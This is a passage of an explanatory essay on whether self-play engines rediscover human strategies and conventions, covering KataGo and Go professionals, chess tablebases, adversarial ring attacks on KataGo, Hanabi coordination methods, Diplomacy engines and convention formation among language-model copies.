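Players disagree less about how well they understand what they have learned. Nam thinks even the best have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves. Kim Chae-young describes learning from KataGo as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. This may be more than memorisation, since human masters also rely on trained intuition. But both accounts fit the lack of a clear improvement after move 60, where a player without the engine's answer would need a principle or very good intuition.

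Lee has become more hopeful about the game, and told MIT Technology Review that AI might help people to play a masterpiece. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lee compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and took Go as proof that people improve quickly as they learn from AI. Lee is well placed to judge, but Shin is an exceptional player and would probably have been one without KataGo.

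### What professionals gave up

Professionals agreed with engines after 2017 because they adopted the engines' moves, so the agreement can't support the idea that people and engines reach the same strategies independently. It also doesn't show that the new patterns are the best ones, because so many players study with the same engine. South Korean professionals now use KataGo more than any other program. If KataGo rates one joseki a fraction of a percentage point above another, a player has little reason to choose the lower-rated one, so a near-tie in the engine's evaluation can turn into a large majority in professional games. Researchers would have to compare the choices of separately trained engines to find out which new patterns reflect more than the evaluations of a single engine, because game records alone can't show this.

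Professionals abandoned many of the joseki that generations of teachers and professionals had refined. Among the top tenth of players, the combined share of 2021's ten favourite patterns rose by about 63 percentage points between 2003 and 2021, so the share of all other patterns fell by the same amount. In the bottom tenth, the shift was 50 points. Some of this change may have come from ordinary changes of fashion before 2017, but the old favourites collapsed in popularity after Leela's release, which suggests that most of it did not.

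Professionals may abandon a joseki that is only slightly inferior, since they can check every sequence with an engine and switching takes little more than study time, so abandoning a joseki does not show that it was bad. In some cases, however, the disagreement with engines was larger, because people had taught students to avoid a move that engines rate highly. One example is the early 3-3 invasion, which Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* describes as a taboo for anyone with some skill.

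## How far engine play is from perfect play

Professionals have come to play more like KataGo by adopting its openings, but this brings them closer to perfect play only if KataGo's judgement is good. Every position in chess or Go has a correct result, the one reached if neither player makes a mistake from then on. A move is perfect if it keeps the best result its player can still force. Nobody knows the correct results for openings on a full-sized board, so the best way to test people and engines is on positions simple enough to solve.

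### Working backward from checkmate

An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a certain few chess pieces and gives the correct result for each. A computer builds it backward from the end of the game:

1. It finds every checkmate and marks it as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
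3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the tablebases for smaller endings have to come first. The computer can also record the distance D to checkmate, counting each side's moves separately:

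D(won position) = 1 + the smallest D among the lost positions it can reach

D(lost position) = 1 + the largest D among all the positions it can reach

Complete tablebases cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In them, the winner takes the shortest route and the loser takes the longest. The procedure doesn't depend on human opinion or on a neural network's estimate.

People misjudged the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Two bishops can checkmate a lone king, so White, with the bishops, wins by capturing the knight without losing a bishop. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence in which Black keeps the king and knight together near a corner, for example with the knight on b7. The bishops seemed unable to break up this position, and for more than a century theorists believed that Black could draw by reaching it.

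In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the whole ending. White almost always wins, except where Black can save the game at once, but capturing the knight can take as many as 66 moves. White can force Black out of the corner and then, with very accurate play, prevent the same defence in another corner. A human player would see no progress for much of that time. The computer didn't have to look 66 moves ahead, because each round of marking extended the known wins by one move.

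The old verdict is still partly right in tournaments, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. This lets Black escape some of the longest losses. FIDE allowed extra moves for this ending for a few years but returned to fifty in 1992.

Neural engines also make mistakes in solved endings. Husna and Müller describe an experiment in which Haque and colleagues compared Leela Chess Zero with perfect play. More training and deeper search both improved its play a lot, but even the strongest network with a deep search was far from perfect in some difficult five-piece endings.

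### KataGo against an exact solver

An engine can be less accurate than its reputation suggests. Two leading Awari programs were thought to be almost perfect until Romein and Bal solved the game in 2002. The solution showed that one program had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and the other only 87%.

Nobody can solve Go on a full board, so *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgames in which most of the board is settled and the rest has split into small separate areas. A solver works out each area on its own and combines the results. The hardest test was a set of 22 composed puzzles in which White wins by half a point with perfect play, so White loses the game by giving up a single point.

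With 100 playouts per move, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of these puzzles. On 126 easier positions, many with several winning moves, it found one 98% of the time. KataGo also played games against the solver from the easier positions, with 500 playouts per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of those games.

More search did not always help. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo still preferred a losing move after more than 200,000 playouts. In another, it found a winning move after a short search but abandoned it after a longer one. Husna and Müller think the network has not learned the exact relative values of the moves and often prefers a simple capture that gains slightly less.

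Composed puzzles are harder than typical endgames, so these figures don't show how often KataGo loses a winning position in an ordinary game. But openings are far more complicated than these puzzles, and no solver exists to identify the mistakes KataGo makes there.

### How close people came on small boards

Go also becomes easier to solve on a smaller board. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer believes the largest fully solved board is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. On 5×5, Black starts in the centre and takes the whole board.

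People have been trying to solve Go on the 7×7 board since at least the 1990s. Wu had KataGo analyse 7×7 and 8×8 positions for a couple of months, and it confirmed many of the human lines on 7×7. It also found a surprising move, several moves into one variation, that gains Black a point under Japanese rules, and it improved the result of some side variations by a point or two. Human analysts seem to have come very close to the best play on 7×7, but they had years to study a tiny board. KataGo's corrections are not proofs either.

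Even on 9×9, the smallest commonly used board, an engine's opening book is uncertain. Wu notes that many side variations in KataGo's book have a win rate of around 70%, whereas a solved position would have an exact result. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines rated as drawn in the 2024 version are still rated as drawn, but some other evaluations have changed considerably.

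The same reasoning applies to the full board. With a komi of 7.5 points the score can't be tied, so every move is either winning or losing under perfect play. If KataGo rates one move at 52% and another at 49%, both could be winning or both losing, so a small difference in percentage doesn't establish that one move is truly better.

### A blind spot that amateurs don't share

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much cruder error than the subtle ones described so far. They found it by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

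The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and fails to defend it before the adversary can capture it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 playouts per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an adversary trained to beat it. With ten million playouts per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

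The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player that human amateurs beat. An engine can therefore have a high rating against ordinary opponents and still play very badly in some positions. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

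Wu thinks the network learned to judge whether a group is alive by a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Rings are rare in self-play, and since both sides use the same network, neither is likely to exploit the other's misjudgement. A person can usually understand the exception after a few examples.

Several other Go engines, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness. Separately trained engines can therefore agree on a mistake, so checking a move with a second engine is not an independent test in the way that checking it with a solver would be. The weakness doesn't imply that the new joseki are bad, since they rarely involve large rings.

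### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the problem. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired network, it won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the repaired engine:

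| Engine under attack | Playouts per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on problem positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| An engine with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

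The percentages don't rank the repairs, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the engines searched to different depths.

In the nine-round experiment, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but each time a new variation on the ring defeated it. The variations look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to handle.

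The engine in the last row was trained to test one possible explanation, that KataGo's network might struggle to recognise a large ring because it mostly passes information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. The engine reached the level of top human players but could still be beaten with the ring. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they haven't ruled out a problem with neural networks more generally.

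Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, in a situation where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 playouts, but was less effective against deeper searches.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary was trained from an early starting point against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 playouts but only 4% at 4,096. In the interview, which Go Magic adapted from the podcast All Things Go, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of rings and other features to cover with examples.

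### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving two handicap stones in each. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points, while 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the news agency Yonhap, puts it at 18.5.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. A fast computer can still run thousands of playouts in 20 seconds, so KataGo could probably still play well.

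| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that an early move in the first game surprised Shin, and he lost heavily. He had hoped to win all three games but now thought even one win would be difficult.

Shin planned to simplify the second game, so he chose a long joseki that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing. 羊城晚报 explains that professionals avoid fights with engines because when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent has to assume that the engine has already worked out the continuation.

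The third game was quieter. Both sides mostly took territory until Shin attacked at move 80, built up a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and turned it into points. He then played the endgame cautiously, counting the score again and again.

People had already beaten KataGo with the ring attack, some of them without a handicap, but Shin seems to have won by playing good ordinary Go. His win was unexpected, since KataGo had dominated earlier games in which it gave professionals two stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overlooks the ring attack wins when it calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

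The margins give a rough idea of the gap in strength. If the head start was worth 17 to 18.5 points, Shin lost 12.5 to 14 points of it in the second game and 5.5 to 7 in the third. KataGo would have won both games if he had lost as many points from an even start. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, and three games are a small sample. The result suggests that under these conditions two stones were about enough to make up the difference between KataGo and the best human player.

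At the start of the third game, an engine estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%, assuming he would play like an engine from then on. Few people in the Go world had been nearly that confident before the match, and he had already lost once with the same two-stone handicap.

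## Hanabi and Diplomacy, where success depends on shared conventions

A perfect move in chess or Go is perfect against every opponent, so a computer can solve an endgame without knowing anything about the players. For the same reason, these games can't show whether engines would arrive at human conventions. A convention works only because others expect it, so testing this requires a game in which players depend on partners.

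### Why expectations don't matter in chess

Suppose a two-player game is worth v to White with correct play. White has a strategy that scores at least v against anything Black does, and Black has one that holds White to at most v. If both play such strategies, White scores exactly v, even if they learned separately and each expected the other to play differently.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that when two players have directly opposed interests, different equilibria are interchangeable. White can play its part of one equilibrium and Black its part of another, and neither does worse. Separate AlphaZero training runs could therefore settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez and still be able to play each other.

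Partners have no such guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together and must each choose between two restaurants. They like both equally and only care about meeting. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
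| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equally good solutions, and if A follows one while B follows the other, both get nothing. A should go to Luigi's if B is more likely than not to go there, and studying the restaurants more carefully wouldn't help A decide.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built an account of convention on such problems. His other examples include which side of the road to drive on and who should call back when a phone call is cut off. In his definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if:

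1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other, incompatible regularity, as long as at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last condition on the list makes a convention arbitrary. Some later philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a group was to end up with one solution rather than another.

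In self-play, an engine's partner is a copy of itself and follows the same conventions. Any workable convention can therefore succeed, and the score doesn't indicate which one people use.

### How a hint in Hanabi comes to mean more than it says

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players together build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or a number and pointing out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and each discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25.

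Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That isn't enough to tell players both the colour and the number of all the cards they need to play, so even first-time players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points out a single red card before anyone has played red, the card is probably the red 1, because the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

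Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack is ready for its 2 and the red stack is empty. Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but Carl will assume it is the white one and try to play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, sees the mistake coming. Anna's hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Carl's red 2 then fits on top of it, and Anna has got two cards played with one hint.

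Much of this follows from assuming that teammates are trying to help. But Ben also has to know which of his cards Anna means, and it is a convention that she means the newest. Players could also agree that a red hint means "play your newest card" and a blue one means "discard your oldest". Any such code works if both partners know it.

Bard and colleagues trained engines for Hanabi by self-play. In the two-player game, the best engines from three training methods averaged 20.64, 22.73 and 23.92 points when playing with copies of themselves. The researchers then paired eleven separately trained engines, ten of them from a single method. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply when it played with the others, in some cases almost to zero. The researchers count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, so misunderstandings can lower scores a lot. They also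 tried to pair a learned engine with SmartBot, a hand-written one. SmartBot crashed because its code relied on partners never making certain moves, and the learned engine made them.

The engines developed different codes. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used a different colour hint for each card the partner should play. Both did well in self-play.

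Rainbow, the weakest of the three training methods, produced nearly the same strategy in every run. Its engines mostly hinted numbers, typically to signal that the newest card was playable. The runs may have agreed more because of Rainbow's limitations than because the strategy was good. Bard and colleagues suspect that they agreed because a Rainbow engine remembers only the last action, which leaves it few strategies to choose from, and because early failures gave all the runs similar starting estimates.

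### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to train engines to cooperate with partners they had never met. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both get a point if they pull the same one. Because the levers look alike, the best they can do is choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

If one lever pays only 0.9, two strangers who choose at random among the other nine earn 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, so they can both choose it and get 0.9 for certain. Self-play would never find this solution, because an engine that practises with itself can always agree on one of the levers that pay a full point.

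Self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the partners' expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to relabel them. In each training game, each partner gets its own random recolouring of the cards. If one uses red to mean "play your newest card", the other may see that hint as blue, so the code stops working and the engine has no reason to keep it. A hint still shows correctly which cards share a colour, so its literal meaning survives.

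Hu and colleagues trained twelve engines with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds:

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the other engines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the prediction task, the engine had to predict whether its own cards were playable or safe to discard. Used alone, this task helped slightly more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it encouraged engines to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Neither addition changed an engine's score much when it played with itself, so the engines had gained almost nothing from arbitrary codes.

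Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, then each played one game with an Other-Play engine and one with a strong self-play engine. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play engine, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play engine. In this test, teams kept the points they had scored before losing. The Other-Play engine's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Without a score for two club members playing together, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap came from misunderstandings rather than ordinary mistakes.

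The self-play engine in this test had done better than the worst cases in the table, averaging 20.99 points with engines that differed from it only in their random seed. Separate training runs had evidently arrived at compatible conventions, but people still couldn't work with them. So agreement between runs is poor evidence that an engine has found the conventions people would find, at least when the runs share a design.

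Other-Play removes only arbitrary choices that depend on interchangeable labels, such as card colours. An engine can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the trained engines did. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show that Other-Play can also leave ties between conventions. If reading a hint as "play your newest card" worked exactly as well as "play your oldest", recolouring the cards would not favour either, so separately trained engines could choose differently and fail when paired. The researchers add a tie-breaking rule but conclude that it misses the point, because they wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

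### Learning Hanabi from people

A more direct approach is to give an engine examples of how people play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of human games, so that researchers could test engines without recruiting people each time. They released only 3,079 of the games to encourage methods that need little human data. They still described coordination with people as a significant open problem.

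In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and improve them using only the results of self-play. These programs achieved the best results so far on two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. For Hanabi, the researchers also gave the models the conventions that human players use. The resulting programs played better with a bot called Will-Hanabi than earlier engines did. Using these programs to guide the choice of conventions during self-play gave the best results yet with both Will-Hanabi and the stand-ins trained on human games.

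The models had learned from human writing and, in Hanabi, were given the conventions outright, so they didn't rediscover them, though the engineering is impressive. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without human examples. It blocks off parts of the game during training so that the engine meets many kinds of imperfect partner. Kang and colleagues report strong results with people on several benchmarks. An engine trained this way may have learned to tolerate unfamiliar habits without picking up human ones.

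### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Hanabi players share one score, whereas Diplomacy is competitive, though players can hardly win without help. Seven European powers fight over 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. Support works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. Two players who attack a third must therefore agree on who moves and who supports, but in the "no-press" version that researchers mostly use, they can't talk.

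If nobody wins outright, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of every player's squared centre count. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an engine called DORA entirely by self-play. They began with a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and nearly all the rules. DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction to reduce the influence of chance. Learning from scratch was enough to beat top players in this variant, which has an enormous number of possible moves but no alliances.

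They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by placing one engine among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier engine that learned from human games. The "human-started" engine used DORA's basic learning method but began with networks trained on human games:

| Single engine | Six copies of | Score of the single engine |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
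| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started engine | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started engine | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started engine | 2.2% |

A difference in strength can't explain the results of the two DORA runs. If one were stronger, it should score more than 14.3% against six copies of the other, but both score well below that. Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs reached different equilibria. For example, one run may expect to support a neighbour's attack, while the other expects the neighbour to support its own. Six copies with the same habit can coordinate with each other, but not with the outsider.

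DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker engine that imitates human players. An even share among seven players would be about 14%, so skill can apparently make up for some misunderstanding. In the two-player variant, by contrast, the same approach easily beat the best humans.

The number of players isn't decisive by itself. Self-play has also produced superhuman engines for six-player poker, where players have little need to cooperate.

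### Keeping a Diplomacy engine close to human play

The next engine in this line of work, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why the penalty is needed by analogy with language. Engines that learned from scratch to cooperate through free-form messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained.

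The researchers first trained a network to imitate human players. For each possible action a, it gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose it. Diplodocus then maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ),

where u is the expected score of its strategy π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ).

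D is zero if the engine chooses exactly as people do, and becomes large if it often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ),

where Q(a) is the expected score after that action. Suppose people choose action A half the time and action B 1% of the time, but B is worth 5 percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, the engine still prefers A by about 30 to 1. With λ = 0.01, it prefers B by about 3 to 1, and with λ = 0.0001 it practically always plays B. The penalty thus settles near-ties in favour of the human habit, while a large enough advantage can still override it.

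During training, Diplodocus plays against a mixture of players with high and low values of λ, since some people follow common practice more closely than others. In a real game it models its opponents with the same kind of mixture, but after the first turn it uses only λ = 0.0001 for itself. It therefore predicts that others will play much as people do and chooses the moves that work best against them.

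Without the penalty, an engine that started with networks trained on human games still drifted away from human moves as it learned by ordinary self-play. In games among a varied set of engines, it scored an average of 15%, while two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

The researchers also held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one engine and six people, and nobody knew which player was the engine. BRBot, in the table below, learned the best response to the imitation network:

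| Engine | Average score in 50 games | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is almost three times the standard error of the difference and is probably real. Three expert players judged the engines' games without knowing which engine was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

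### Naming conventions in groups of language models

Hanabi and Diplomacy engines get their partners' habits already formed, either from a copy or from human data. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a convention forms in a group, using 24 copies of a language model paired at random. Every round, each partner chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

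The study used four models from 2023 and 2024, and with each model the whole group came to use a single letter. Although the ten letters were equally useful, groups settled on some much more often than others, and the favourites varied from model to model.

The bias sometimes emerged even when the copies had no measurable initial preference. In a version with just the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 began by choosing M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. By the third round, their choices favoured M. The copies reacted differently to mirror-image experiences: after playing M against Q and then Q against M, a copy chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this add up, because a letter that matches more often is then chosen by more copies.

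In large groups, the bias can completely determine the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of game, used simulated players that chose words with probabilities measured from real models. According to the summary in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), every group above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. In some cases the other word would also have been stable, but no group starting from the same conditions reached it. Using the winning word could still count as a convention under Lewis's definition, which requires only that an alternative would work. It would hardly count as one if arbitrariness depends on how likely each solution was to emerge.

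It is also unclear how much the groups worked out for themselves. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training data and reproduced its expected result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the copies still have to adapt to choices they can't know in advance in order to agree, and that recalling the experiment doesn't easily explain the group biases. The reply seems right about the biases. It is less surprising that the groups agreed at all, because they earned points for matching, and much simpler programs reach agreement under such rewards.

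The models differ from people in how firmly they hold to a convention. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on a letter, then added copies that always used the other one. Laboratory experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group must hold out in this way to change the group's convention. For the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate this share for seven. All seven estimates fell outside the range it gives for people, 21% to 25%.

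## What decides whether engines and people agree

Self-play brought engines close to human opening theory in chess and partway to it in Go. In games that depend on partners, self-play mostly produced habits that people could not work with.

| Game and engine | Rediscovered | Discarded | Did training runs agree? | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, AlphaZero | Popular openings and textbook piece values | Reluctance to advance a rook's pawn early | Yes on piece values; two against two on the reply to the Ruy Lopez | Took up particular ideas, but hardly changed their first moves |
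| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Five common joseki | Standard versions of some joseki, in favour of new variants | Unknown, because the joseki record covers one run | Replaced most of their favourite corner patterns within a few years |
| Hanabi, self-play engines | Hints as signals to play or discard a card | Human readings of many hints | Often not | Club players usually lost all their lives with a self-play partner |
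| Diplomacy, DORA | No specific human strategy on record, though it beat top players one against one | Probably human habits of mutual support | No | Experts preferred to cooperate with an engine that stayed close to human play |

Adoption, the last column, can't explain why engines agreed with earlier generations of players, because it came afterwards. The other columns suggest several possible causes: how much two moves differ in payoff, how soon a mistake does harm, how thoroughly people had explored the position, how far people can calculate, and how much depends on other players' expectations.

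### How many games it takes to notice a difference

If one opening is much better than another, almost any learner should find out. If the two are a near-tie, with almost equal expected results, luck and habit can decide between them. A standard formula gives a rough idea of where the border lies. To tell two openings apart by counting wins, players need about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

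games with each, where p is the typical win rate and d is the true gap. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference between two equal openings at 5% (95% confidence), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). With win rates near 50%, the formula reduces to 3.92/d².

As an illustration, suppose that a community of players produces 200 games a year with each opening:

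| True gap in win rate | Games needed with each opening | Years needed | Chance that the worse opening is ahead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 392 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49 | 29% |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 196 | 39% |

With a gap of 10 points, nearly every such community would soon prefer the better opening, and so would an engine. With a gap of 1 point, about two communities in five would have seen better results from the worse opening after two years. If most of their players then switched to it, they would play few new games with the better one, and the mistake could last for generations because players would regard it as settled theory.

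The calculation assumes that every game has a winner and that equally strong players use both openings. Draws reduce the number of games needed. If the best players favour one opening, the results can mislead no matter how many games are played. People can also learn without counting results. One game and a short explanation are enough to show that a move loses a knight for nothing, which makes large gaps even easier to find. Small gaps can rarely be shown so clearly.

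Real archives are small by this standard. In shogi, or Japanese chess, professionals played between 2,370 and 2,775 official games a year from 2011 to 2021, according to Kosaku's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*. The total for those years is 28,484 games, fewer than the illustration requires for one of two openings that differ by a point.

AlphaZero played more than enough games to compare two openings, but self-play stops testing both evenly once the network favors one. When two openings are nearly equal in strength, separate training runs can therefore settle on different ones, as happened with the Ruy Lopez, much as human communities do.

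### Where the payoff is not enough

Two cases don't fit easily. KataGo loses the game when it misjudges a large ring of stones, yet it kept making this mistake even though amateurs could see the danger. And in chess, theorists believed for more than a century that the ending of two bishops against a knight was a draw, when it is a win for the bishops.

Exploration explains the first case better. Rings rarely arise in self-play, so KataGo had few chances to learn from its mistake, however large the difference in payoff. Human Go players had a similar problem with the early 3-3 invasion. Teachers forbade it, so people played few of the games that might have shown the ban was wrong.

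The bishops' ending was hard to calculate, and few people could play the long win accurately against good resistance. Between human players the position may have been close to a draw, so the wrong verdict did them little harm. Limits on calculation can therefore shrink the payoff difference people experience, even though the difference under perfect play stays the same.

The delay before a move's consequences appear seems to matter too. A player who leaves the queen undefended loses it on the next move, whereas the benefit of a white pawn on h6 may come much later, and people were slow to appreciate it. But beginners in Go can follow a ladder to its end, however long, because every step is the same. The amount of separate calculation apparently matters more to people than the number of moves, which makes the effect of delay hard to distinguish from the limits of calculation.

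Hanabi needs a different explanation. Two codes for hints can be almost equally good, like two chess openings, but a player who uses a different code from their partner can ruin the game. More self-play wouldn't help, because an engine can't learn from it which code a future partner expects.

### Backgammon: a near-tie that changed sides

Backgammon is a dice race in which players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Each player counts the points down from 24 to 1, then takes the checkers off. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the start. Two checkers on the same point protect each other and block the opponent. A win counts double (a gammon) if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off.

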